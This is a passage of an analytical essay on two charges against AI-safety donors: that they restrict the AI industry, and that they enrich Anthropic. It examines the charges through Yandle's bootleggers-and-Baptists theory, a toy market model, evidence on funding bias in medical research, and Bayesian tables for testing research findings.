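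Accelerationists are right that groups funded by safety donors sponsored SB 1047, supported binding rules in other states and opposed federal attempts to override them. But the American laws that passed mostly require companies to publish plans and report accidents. They do not stop anyone from training a model, and they probably have not slowed the industry much. The argument that safety donors seriously restrict the industry therefore rests on proposals by the donors' allies that failed or have not yet passed.

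## Whether both charges can be true at once

Some of the AI industry's political groups make both charges together. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were accusing "doomers" of impeding American progress and of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. These charges contradict each other only if they concern the same people, companies and years, and only if both are about what donors want or both are about what their money does. They appear to conflict because Anthropic is responsible for a good deal of American progress in AI.

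### Where the charges can differ

People who worry about AI safety want different things. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems on their own. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, was among them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". If the protesters want to restrict the industry while Anthropic wants rules that suit itself, accelerationists can be right about the protesters and AI ethics critics can be right about the company.

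The companies have similar internal divisions. According to Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), more than 1,200 OpenAI and Anthropic employees signed a statement that summer asking the White House to slow their employers down.

Donors are harder to sort into camps. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and signed the institute's call for a six-month pause in 2023. Anyone who makes both charges against him can't reconcile them by saying that they apply to different camps.

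Both charges can be true if some companies lose while others gain. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) recounts that Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay calling himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". If Sacks is right, regulation driven by fear can restrict most of the industry and still help Anthropic, one of its leaders.

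Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within a week, Dario Amodei published a rebuttal that stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). None of this really answers Sacks, because a company can agree with officials about most things and still want rules that hurt its rivals. A better reply is that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had just endorsed, exempts companies from its main duties if their revenue is below $500 million, a threshold few start-ups reach.

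Both charges can also be true if they concern different years. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2024 the lobbying arm of another grantee sponsored SB 1047, a bill that OpenAI opposed. The grant may have helped OpenAI grow, and the bill would have restricted it.

Finally, a donor's aim can differ from the result. A donor might want to slow AI down but pay for a campaign that leads to a badly designed law, which protects the largest companies. Economists had named this pattern long before anyone applied the name to AI.

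### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them. Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because the laws remove their legal competition for the day. The two groups can support the same law without cooperating.

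Sixteen years later, Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that social regulation lasts when both groups want it. The Baptists supply the moral case and monitor whether officials enforce the law, while the bootleggers supply political money. He added that bootleggers "want to limit competition, not intake", so they would support a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking. By the same logic, an AI company that behaved like a bootlegger would favour a licence that kept new rivals out but oppose a cap on how much AI anyone could train or sell.

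In one of Yandle's examples, courts and regulators in the early 1990s closed more than five million acres of federal timberland in the Pacific Northwest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose sharply, and it earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81 per cent more than a year earlier. It was therefore true both that the owl campaign hurt the timber industry and that it enriched a large timber company.

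Yandle also suggests that one sign of such a law is that it treats newcomers more harshly than established firms. In 1977, for example, Congress required expensive scrubbers at all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups as well as producers of dirtier coal in the eastern states, who would otherwise have lost business to cleaner coal from the west. American laws on frontier AI mostly do the reverse, placing the heaviest duties on the largest developers. A licensing scheme for anyone who wanted to train a powerful model would be more like the scrubber rule.

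The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He cast people who sincerely fear extinction as the Baptists, and chief executives who would make more money if the government protected them from start-ups and open-source software as the bootleggers. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, he wrote, but those banks had since become much larger.

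In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) repeated the argument on behalf of Andreessen's firm and made both charges at once. He wrote that advocacy groups funded by large philanthropic networks use doomsday scenarios to shape laws, and that their work often helps incumbents. He also noted that more than 1,000 small community banks have closed since Dodd-Frank. But small American banks had been closing and merging for decades before the law, so the number alone is weak evidence of its effect.

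Andreessen went beyond Yandle by saying that some of the Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. But unlike a bootlegger, who profits when a law removes competitors, a researcher with a safety grant earns the same salary however many companies sell chatbots. The researcher may still have a reason to exaggerate, but so may the AI ethicists whom Andreessen puts in the same category, and venture capitalists whose investments would suffer under strict rules.

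Later events also fit Andreessen's theory poorly. In 2023 OpenAI was an obvious candidate for the cartel he described, because Sam Altman was asking Congress to require licences for AI. By 2026 Andreessen and OpenAI's president were funding the same campaign for light regulation.

Accelerationists often cite Nirit Weiss-Blatt's totals of safety funding, but she has also made the advertising argument. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), she wrote that alarm over AI's power "supports OpenAI's sales pitch" to investors and future employees. She adapted the point from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had argued that fears about Facebook swinging elections made the company's advertising look more powerful. In the same article, she attacked people for making "AI panic" their product, and gave effective altruist institutes as a prime example.

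Weiss-Blatt can consistently say both things because Altman sells AI, while the institutes, in her view, promote fear of it. She does not work out whether alarm helps or hurts OpenAI overall. The same warning might persuade an investor to buy shares and a senator to draft a licensing bill, and the net effect would depend on which mattered more to the company.

### A made-up market

A simple model with illustrative numbers can show when one law would make both charges true. Suppose four identical firms sell the same AI service. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs 10 to supply. Each firm independently chooses the output that maximises its profit, given what the others sell.

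A firm maximizes its profit when twice its own output equals 90 minus its rivals' output. With n identical firms, each therefore sells 90/(n + 1) units and makes a profit equal to the square of that number. Four firms sell 18 units each, for a total of 72, at a price of 28. Each makes 18 per unit, for a profit of 324.

Suppose a law imposes a fixed compliance cost, which a firm must pay however much it sells. Firms leave the market until those that remain can cover the cost.

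| Compliance cost | Who pays | Firms left | Total output | Profit of each remaining firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 4 | 72 | 324 |
| 200 | One large firm | 4 | 72 | 124 for that firm, 324 for the others |
| 400 | Every firm | 3 | 67.5 | 106.25 |
| 550 | Every firm | 2 | 60 | 350 |
| 1,000 | Every firm | 1 | 45 | 1,025 |

If compliance costs each firm 1,000, both charges are true. Two firms would earn only 900 each before paying that cost, so only one can survive. Total output falls by more than a third, and the survivor earns over three times as much as before.

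At a cost of 400, only the accelerationists are right, because one firm leaves, the industry shrinks, and the other three firms are also worse off. The row with a cost of 200 matches Mike Levine's reply to Deborah Raji about rules for frontier models. One firm loses money, its rivals are unharmed, and customers can buy as much as before.

A more expensive law does not always help the firms that survive it. At a cost of 550, two firms remain, and each earns slightly more than it did without the law. At a cost of 600, the same two firms earn 300 each, less than they did without the law. The survivors gain only if the law drives out enough competition to make up for what it costs them.

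Identical firms would also have little reason to lobby for the harshest law, because none could know which would survive. A one-in-four chance of earning 1,025, and otherwise nothing, is worth about 256 on average, less than the 324 each firm already earns. A firm interested only in profit should want the law if it thinks its chance of surviving is above about 32 per cent. In the real industry, Google has more reason for such confidence than Anthropic, because it had a very profitable business before it sold chatbots, but it opposed SB 1047.

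The model leaves out a great deal, including competition over quality, investors who will cover a company's losses for years, and any accidents the law might prevent. But it suggests that compliance costs must be very large compared with profits before a law can eliminate most of the competition. No American AI law now in force seems to impose costs anywhere near that large.

### From share price to alarm and back

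In his September 2026 post on X, Kevin Bass argues that each charge helps make the other true, in what he calls a "self-amplifying feedback loop". Bass claims that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, so a higher share price means larger grants. In his account, the grants pay for METR's evaluations and the Tarbell Center's journalism. The alarm these cause creates demand for evaluators and makes Anthropic's models look powerful. Anthropic then grows, its shares rise and the donors have more to give.

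Bass hasn't established where the loop starts, because Moskovitz's spokesman has not said which nonprofit holds the shares. The connection to METR is also weaker than Bass suggests. He says METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but METR refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, and its list of supporters, which is incomplete, names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list does mention recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money. Tallinn has said that his giving rises and falls with his wealth, so some of METR's income may depend slightly on the value of Anthropic's shares, though not by the route Bass describes.

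METR has a more direct reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Elizabeth Barnes, who runs METR, has acknowledged that AI companies give it free access to their models for evaluations, and that several also give it access for other research. Losing this access would make an evaluator's work much harder. This dependence would be a problem even if Moskovitz had never bought a share. METR has still questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report, as Mowshowitz noted in October 2026.

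For some other groups, the grants are easy to confirm. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. But the list does not show that the money came from Anthropic shares. Moskovitz was a billionaire long before Anthropic existed, and Coefficient Giving now has other donors.

Bass's claim that a higher share price will lead to more giving is better supported. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's new fund will start with 5 per cent of its shares, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If Anthropic's value rose by half from that baseline, the fund's stake could slightly more than double in value. But more giving by Anthropic would not necessarily mean more alarm about extinction, because the company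 says these shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, and its main example of what the fund might do is help workers cope with AI's effects on jobs.

The step from alarm back to the share price has the least evidence. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies that sell shares to the American public have to disclose their main risks, so the warning is poor evidence of a sales tactic. Bass also undermines this step when he warns that Anthropic may create hysteria until American AI slows down and China wins. In that case Anthropic would presumably lose customers, its shares would fall and the grants would shrink, which would weaken the loop.

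Even if every step worked as Bass says, the loop might not matter much. Suppose that a 10 per cent rise in the share price led to 5 per cent more grants, that those grants raised public alarm by 1 per cent, and that the extra alarm raised the share price by another 0.5 per cent. Each round would be a twentieth the size of the one before, and the process would soon fade. Bass has no estimates for any of these effects, so he can't show that the loop amplifies itself.

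The stock market may provide a rough test. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. If Bass is right, a lasting fall of that size should eventually reduce safety groups' funding and the number of warnings the public hears. It could take years to find out, because grants would probably change slowly and many other things affect how people feel about AI.

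### Slowing Anthropic and enlarging it

None of these distinctions helps someone who claims that a donor's overriding aim is both to slow Anthropic and to enlarge it. A donor could have weaker versions of both aims, such as wanting every frontier company to slow down and Anthropic to stay ahead of the others. But if a rule slowed only Anthropic, the donor would have to choose between these aims, and the choice would show which mattered more.

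On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the New York Times published a statement from Moskovitz, which Jacobine reproduces. He said that he and Cari Tuna had invested in the company "to promote safety, not racing", and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

Someone who wanted above all to enlarge Anthropic would be unlikely to say this on the day of its stock market debut. Moskovitz had little money of his own at stake, because he had already moved his shares into a nonprofit. But a slower Anthropic would probably be worth less, so the nonprofit would have less to give away if it still held the shares.

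The statement is not decisive, however, because Moskovitz asked all the leading companies to slow down together, which could preserve Anthropic's position. A call for Anthropic alone to slow down would have been stronger evidence, as would grants to groups that campaign against the company. Holly Elmore says that Coefficient Giving has refused to fund hers. Andreessen would probably be more cynical. In his 2023 essay he quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin," and suggested that people who build or fund AI while warning about it are boasting.

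The statement is also better evidence of what Moskovitz wanted in 2026 than of what he wanted in 2021. He could have come up with the safety explanation after the race became embarrassing, though he gave Politico much the same account in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller. He also reportedly believed in the early years that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier, although some employees later said this was never an explicit commitment. If so, he could have invested in the company without wanting it to race anyone.

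Émile Torres argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that people who fear AI have probably done more to speed it up than accelerationists have. One of Torres's examples is the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, and afterward Hassabis asked the investor Peter Thiel, another of the summit's founders, for money to start DeepMind. Thiel provided $1.85 million, and Tallinn invested the following year.

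OpenAI and Anthropic came later, and safety donors helped fund both. Altman has written, partly as a joke, that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". By 2023 Tallinn was calling for a pause, and a year later groups funded by safety donors were trying to pass SB 1047. Torres accuses the movement of creating a danger and then claiming that the only way to avoid disaster is to put it in charge.

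How much the donors sped up the race depends on what would have happened without them. Tallinn argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have backed Anthropic if he had not. He has an obvious reason to believe this, but he is probably right. The $124 million round he led was only about 3 per cent of the $4 billion that Amazon had invested by mid-2024. His argument is less convincing for DeepMind, because few investors in 2010 took human-level AI seriously. But Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and they did not need safety donors' money to do it. Some kind of race would probably have begun anyway, perhaps a few years later.

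Torres does not think the donors planned any of this, and blames their belief that they could build superhuman AI more safely than anyone else. Acting on that belief was risky and may have been arrogant, but it is different from wanting to enrich a company or hold an industry back.

Both charges may be wrong about motive. A donor who mainly wanted to prevent a catastrophe could have invested in a careful company in 2021, supported a safety bill in 2024 and called for a slowdown in 2026 as AI became more powerful. That motive explains the sequence better than either charge does. The donors helped to start AI companies, which is hard to explain if they mainly wanted to restrict AI, and one of them criticised Anthropic on the day it went public, which is hard to explain if they mainly wanted to enlarge it.

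This explanation is hard to test because a donor can describe almost any grant as a way to prevent a catastrophe. It would become less believable, though, if donors kept defending Anthropic after it dropped safeguards they had once insisted on, or if they steered money away from researchers who criticised the company. Good motives would not settle the argument about effects either, since the bootleggers in Yandle's example profited from laws that the Baptists sincerely supported.

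## What each charge predicts about research findings

Donors' motives are hard to test, but much of the research they pay for is public. If their funding is biased towards a conclusion, the studies they support should lean towards it more than other studies of the same question. A funder can cause this even if every researcher is honest, by choosing whom to support, which questions to ask and which results to publicise. Researchers may also keep quiet for fear of losing their grants.

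### Forty honest grantees

Suppose 100 honest researchers apply for grants to study whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and half of them expect the risk to be high. The funder supports 60 per cent of that half and 20 per cent of the rest, so it funds 30 researchers who expect high risk and 10 who don't. Three quarters of the grantees expect high risk, compared with half of the applicants, although nobody has changed their mind.

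A funder may select people who take a danger seriously without being prejudiced, because those people may have thought about it for longer and written better proposals. A survey of the grantees would then be a poor guide to what researchers in general believe.

Grantees' findings would probably lean less than their opinions do. Suppose researchers who expect high risk get alarming results in 60 per cent of their studies, and other researchers get them in 40 per cent. Applicants would then produce alarming results half the time, and grantees 55 per cent of the time. The gap would be wider in fields where methods leave more room for judgement.

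It can also grow over time. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows this with the history of some heart drugs. In the 1980s doctors prescribed these drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent heart attacks. The Harvard professor Bernard Lown, who had proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs might sometimes make the heartbeat worse. His group judged treatments by whether patients survived. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, measured how well the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks instead of years.

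The quicker method made the drugs look good, and drug companies funded the researchers who used it. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised regulators, and their method became the standard one. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs increased them. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. But Morganroth had held the same views before companies paid him, and several researchers with industry funding helped to lead the 1989 trial.

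Holman and Bruner also built a computer model of 20 researchers comparing two treatments. One works 50 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent, but each researcher's methods make the treatments look somewhat better or worse than they are. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods favour the inferior treatment. Occasionally a researcher leaves and the replacement copies a colleague's methods, with colleagues who run more trials more likely to be copied. Even modest funding makes the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, although every researcher updates their beliefs rationally.

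The company can do this only if researchers use different methods, because otherwise it has nobody to favour. Even a neutral funder can make things worse if it rewards productive researchers, because it will reward the ones whom the company has already made productive. In the simulations, the neutral funder did more good when it ignored trials that the company had paid for.

AI safety seems to meet these conditions. Researchers disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, and safety donors pay for many of the fellowships that train newcomers. A test that gives experts weeks to get dangerous help from a chatbot will probably produce more alarming results than an hour of observing ordinary users. A funder could prefer the longer test for good reasons and still end up with a more alarming set of studies. But a model of 20 simulated scientists cannot show whether this effect exists in AI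 research, or how large it is.

### Questions, results and silence

A funder can also pay for questions whose answers are unlikely to hurt it, and the resulting studies can still be accurate. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40 per cent focused on lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and only 10 per cent on highly processed food. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* reports that the sugar industry once paid for research into a vaccine against tooth decay, which drew attention away from eating less sugar.

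AI companies have preferences too. Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024). They put 39 per cent in a category about learning from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful. Only one paper was about creating a simple example of deception or similar misbehaviour to study. Delaney and colleagues thought neglected subjects like this one might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists or academics.

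A donor who acted on that hint would fund more demonstrations of deception, and the donor's studies would look more alarming than the companies' own. Counting alarming papers would mainly show who had chosen which subject, so a fair comparison needs studies of the same question.

Publicity can mislead people even when the research is sound. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a strategy that American tobacco companies adopted in the 1950s. In the model, scientists test whether a new treatment works better than an old one, and policymakers listen to some of them. A propagandist also sends the policymakers genuine results, but only those that favour the old treatment. In many runs, the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse.

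Small studies make it easier for a propagandist to find misleading results. Suppose the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. In a study of ten patients, there is about a 26 per cent chance that the new treatment will help fewer than five of them, so about 26 of every 100 such studies would make it look worse than the old one. A study of 1,000 patients would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. One alarming conversation with a chatbot is likewise a study with a sample of one, and readers should ask how many unremarkable conversations the researchers had first.

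This can happen without anyone intending it. Weatherall and colleagues found that journalists who try to be fair by reporting one study from each side can mislead the public in much the same way as the propagandist. A reporter who prefers striking results might also mislead the public.

Researchers may also censor themselves when they hear that others have lost funding. Robert Winkle, who at first shared Morganroth's enthusiasm for the heart drugs, lost his industry contracts after he found signs that they could kill. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from a law conference at the University of Toronto because law students had helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

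Direct pressure is easier to count. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who had published trials on subjects such as smoking, diet and exercise whether funders had tried to delay, alter or suppress their findings. Eighteen of the 98 who answered said yes. Most of the complaints were about government funders, and nobody whose trial was funded only by philanthropy or only by industry reported any pressure. The numbers were too small to show that donors behave better than governments, and the survey would have missed any trial that a funder had suppressed completely.

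### The same drugs under different sponsors

Medicine offers the best measurements of how findings vary with funding, because most trial reports identify their funders. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results 1.27 times as often when the manufacturer sponsored them, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

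The sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding (hiding who is getting which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the tilt came from how researchers described their findings.

Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

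One innocent explanation is that companies sponsor trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, controlled for this by comparing trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics under different sponsors. Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's manufacturer, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. On average, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved.

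Most of that advantage disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials, so it seems to have arisen mainly because disappointing results went unpublished. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Researchers can still withhold the results of a registered trial, but other people can see that they're missing.

AI research generally has no such requirement, and it has often been hard to tell who has a stake in a paper. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched more than 10,000 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company, but only three of all the papers searched contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.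 Disclosure may have improved since then, but anyone repeating Oostrom's comparison for AI would first have to work out who funded each paper.

### Donors with nothing to sell

A drug company makes money when doctors prescribe its drug, even if the drug doesn't work. A donor who fears AI has no comparable reason to want a false alarm, which would only waste the donor's money. Such donors should want to know the truth. They can still fool themselves, and people who have spent ten years on a problem may find it hard to conclude that it is minor.

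Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, distinguish beliefs from conflicts of interest in three ways. People can't get rid of their convictions the way they can sell their shares. A sponsor's money pushes findings in a predictable direction, whereas a scientist can become famous on either side of a dispute. And one scientist's beliefs affect mainly that scientist's work, while a sponsor can change a whole field. But Bero and Grundy also describe a Scottish judge who decided in 2005 that a tobacco company's paid experts were less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side, who had devoted their careers to the subject.

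By Bero and Grundy's standards, Anthropic shares are a conflict of interest for any nonprofit that holds them and funds AI research, since the nonprofit could sell them. The donors' fear of AI is a belief, but they have put hundreds of millions of dollars behind it, so it can affect a whole field as a sponsor's interest would, and probably in a consistent direction. The drug evidence is therefore more relevant to the AI-ethics charge, which concerns the success of particular companies, than to the accelerationist charge. It would not make sense to apply the figure of 1.27 from medicine to AI in either case.

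Donors with no product to sell can still distort a field. In 2008 Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's malaria chief, complained in a memo that Gates Foundation money had locked leading malaria scientists into a "cartel". Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reports his worry that the scientists now had an interest in protecting one another's work. The foundation rejected the accusation. Kochi had his own interest in the dispute. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) reports that he also feared the foundation would take over his organisation's policy-making role.

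A nonprofit can also serve a company's interests directly. The tobacco company Philip Morris International agreed in 2018 to finance the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World on condition that its research focused on "tobacco harm reduction" instead of broader controls on tobacco. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* found that a 2020 revision changed the foundation's description from "free from influence" to "free from improper influence". Critics of Coefficient Giving have not shown that it has a comparable agreement with Anthropic.

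### Six kinds of finding

Each charge implies that researchers who depend on safety donors should report some results unusually often. If there is no such bias, they should report each result about as often as other competent researchers who study the same question. One row below concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they compete with the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to.

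| Finding | The accelerationist charge | The AI-ethics charge | No tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is dangerously capable | Too often, because danger justifies rules | Too often, because danger implies power | As often as other researchers find it |
| AI falls short of expectations | Rarely, because weak AI is less frightening | Very rarely, because it hurts sales | Whenever the tests show it |
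| A frontier company's safety work is poor | Often, whichever company it is | Rarely, especially if it is Anthropic | As often as the work is poor |
| Anthropic does better than its rivals | Rarely, because it suggests that companies can police themselves | Often, because it attracts customers and trust | Only where it does |
| Open-weight models are dangerous | Often, along with closed models | Often, and worse than closed models | As often as other researchers find it |
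| Present harms are serious | Fairly often, if the harm supports new rules | Rarely, because it embarrasses the companies | As often as other researchers find it |

Both charges predict the first row, so alarming results about what a model can do are not evidence for one charge over the other. Suppose such a result has a probability of 0.8 under either charge and 0.6 if there is no tilt. Someone who began by thinking the three equally likely would, after one such result, give each charge about 36 per cent and no tilt about 27 per cent. The two charges would still be equally likely after a hundred more results like it. One such result is also only weak evidence against honest research, because careful tests of a dangerous model should produce alarming results.

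The row on open-weight models has nearly the same problem, because a finding that such a model can help someone make a weapon fits both charges. Comparing findings on open and closed models would be more useful. The AI-ethics charge predicts that funded researchers will treat closed models more gently, while accelerationists should expect them to find fault with both.

Accelerationists' prediction about research on present harms depends on which version of their charge they hold. In the first version, donors want the public to fear extinction, so grantees should neglect harms such as biased hiring software. In the second, donors will use any fear that leads to regulation, and grantees should be willing to write about those harms too. The table uses the second version, and anyone who prefers the first should say so before looking at the studies.

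The rows about company safety work and Anthropic's performance are the most useful, because the two charges predict opposite findings there. But the AI-ethics charge makes a clearer prediction about Anthropic than about OpenAI. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders years ago, so a harsh review of OpenAI could please a donor who wanted Anthropic to win.

### A harsh review and a slow tool

This hypothetical example uses invented probabilities to show how two results could change someone's mind. In it, one group funded by safety donors publishes a harsh review of Anthropic, and another finds that AI tools slow workers down.

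| Published result | The accelerationist charge | The AI-ethics charge | No tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh review of Anthropic | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| AI tools slow workers | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Both, if independent | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Probability of each hypothesis afterwards | 37.5% | 2.5% | 60% |

Each hypothesis starts with a one-in-three chance of being true. Multiplying the two probabilities in a column gives the chance of seeing both results if that hypothesis is true. The three products add up to 0.2, and dividing each product by that total gives the bottom row.

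Likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, show where the change comes from. The harsh review is five times as probable under the accelerationist charge as under the AI-ethics charge, and the disappointing result about AI tools is three times as probable, so together they favour the accelerationist charge over the AI-ethics charge by 15 to 1. But they favour the hypothesis of no tilt over the accelerationist charge by only 1.6 to 1. With these numbers, the two findings are strong evidence against the AI-ethics charge but leave the accelerationist charge quite plausible.

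The assumption of independence matters a good deal. The harsh review alone would put the accelerationist charge ahead, at 50 per cent against 40 per cent for no tilt. Adding the result about AI tools reverses the order. If one unusually blunt organisation had published both, the second would be less surprising after the first, and the order might not reverse.

Three hypotheses may also be too few. Some critics inside the safety movement suspect that donors tilt research towards alarm about AI in general and towards favourable treatment of Anthropic in particular. Including that hypothesis would require a fourth column.

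The method fails if someone chooses the evidence after seeing it. A critic who lists only the funded studies that fit a charge, or a defender who lists only the exceptions, behaves like the propagandist in the model by Weatherall and colleagues, who misleads by sharing genuine results selectively.

### Charges that fit every result

A believer in the AI-ethics charge could say that the harsh review was a show of independence, meant to make later praise of Anthropic more convincing. That might be true, but if the charge makes a harsh review more likely, it must make a mild one less likely, because the two probabilities add up to one.

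In the example, a harsh review had a probability of 0.1 if the charge was true, and a mild one 0.9. With no tilt, a mild review had a probability of 0.6, so it would have been evidence for the charge, by 1.5 to 1. If the believer now says that harsh and mild reviews were equally likely under the charge, the probability of a mild one falls to 0.5, below the 0.6 for no tilt. A believer who explains away the harsh review in this way can no longer cite mild ones as evidence for the charge.

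Accelerationists can also fit any finding to their charge by calling alarming studies propaganda and reassuring ones cover for the propaganda. Kevin Bass's loop is hard to refute too, because he expects alarm both to sell Anthropic's models and to slow American AI. Whether Anthropic prospered or struggled after a frightening study, he could say he had predicted it. Defenders of the donors face a similar temptation to treat every alarming study as accurate and every reassuring one as proof of independence, but then no study could show bias.

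Critics could avoid this by registering their predictions in advance, as medical researchers do for trials. Before reading the results, they would write down which groups count as funded, whom to compare them with, what counts as a harsh review, and what result would make them give up the claim. For example, an AI-ethics critic might agree that the charge fails as an account of research if funded reviewers rate Anthropic no more kindly than other reviewers do over the next two years. The critic could still argue that the donors' lobbying helps Anthropic, but that would need separate evidence.

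### What a funder's name can tell a reader

Bias in the research as a whole would not make any particular finding false. If a chatbot gives working instructions for a weapon, it does so no matter who paid for the test. Who funded a result is evidence about how it reached the public, and affects how much weight a reader should give it if nobody else has checked it.

Suppose a neutral tester reports danger 80 per cent of the time when a model is dangerous and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. A reader who starts at even odds and sees a report of danger should think the model has an 80 per cent chance of being dangerous. A second tester, who leans towards alarm, reports danger 95 per cent of the time when a model is dangerous and 60 per cent of the time when it is not. A report of danger from this tester should raise the reader's estimate from 50 per cent to only 61 per cent.

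A reassuring report from the alarmist should carry more weight than one from the neutral tester, lowering the estimate to 11 per cent rather than 20 per cent. So a reader who distrusts safety donors should discount the frightening studies they fund but take the reassuring ones especially seriously. Once others have repeated a test and got the same result, who funded it matters much less.

A grant that lets the donor read a draft and block publication should worry readers more than one that pays a salary and leaves the researcher alone. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing plans for medical trials, recommends disclosing any authority that funders have over a trial's design, analysis and reporting.

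Critics of the donors have funders too. The Ford Foundation's grants to Timnit Gebru's institute and the Algorithmic Justice League went to people who already believed AI was causing harm, which is the same kind of selection by funders. Technology companies have also paid for research on AI ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla found that Google had sponsored FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, in all three years they checked, and Microsoft and Facebook had each done so in two. Ford's money would presumably encourage criticism of the industry and Google's would discourage it, so the overall effect on the field is hard to guess.

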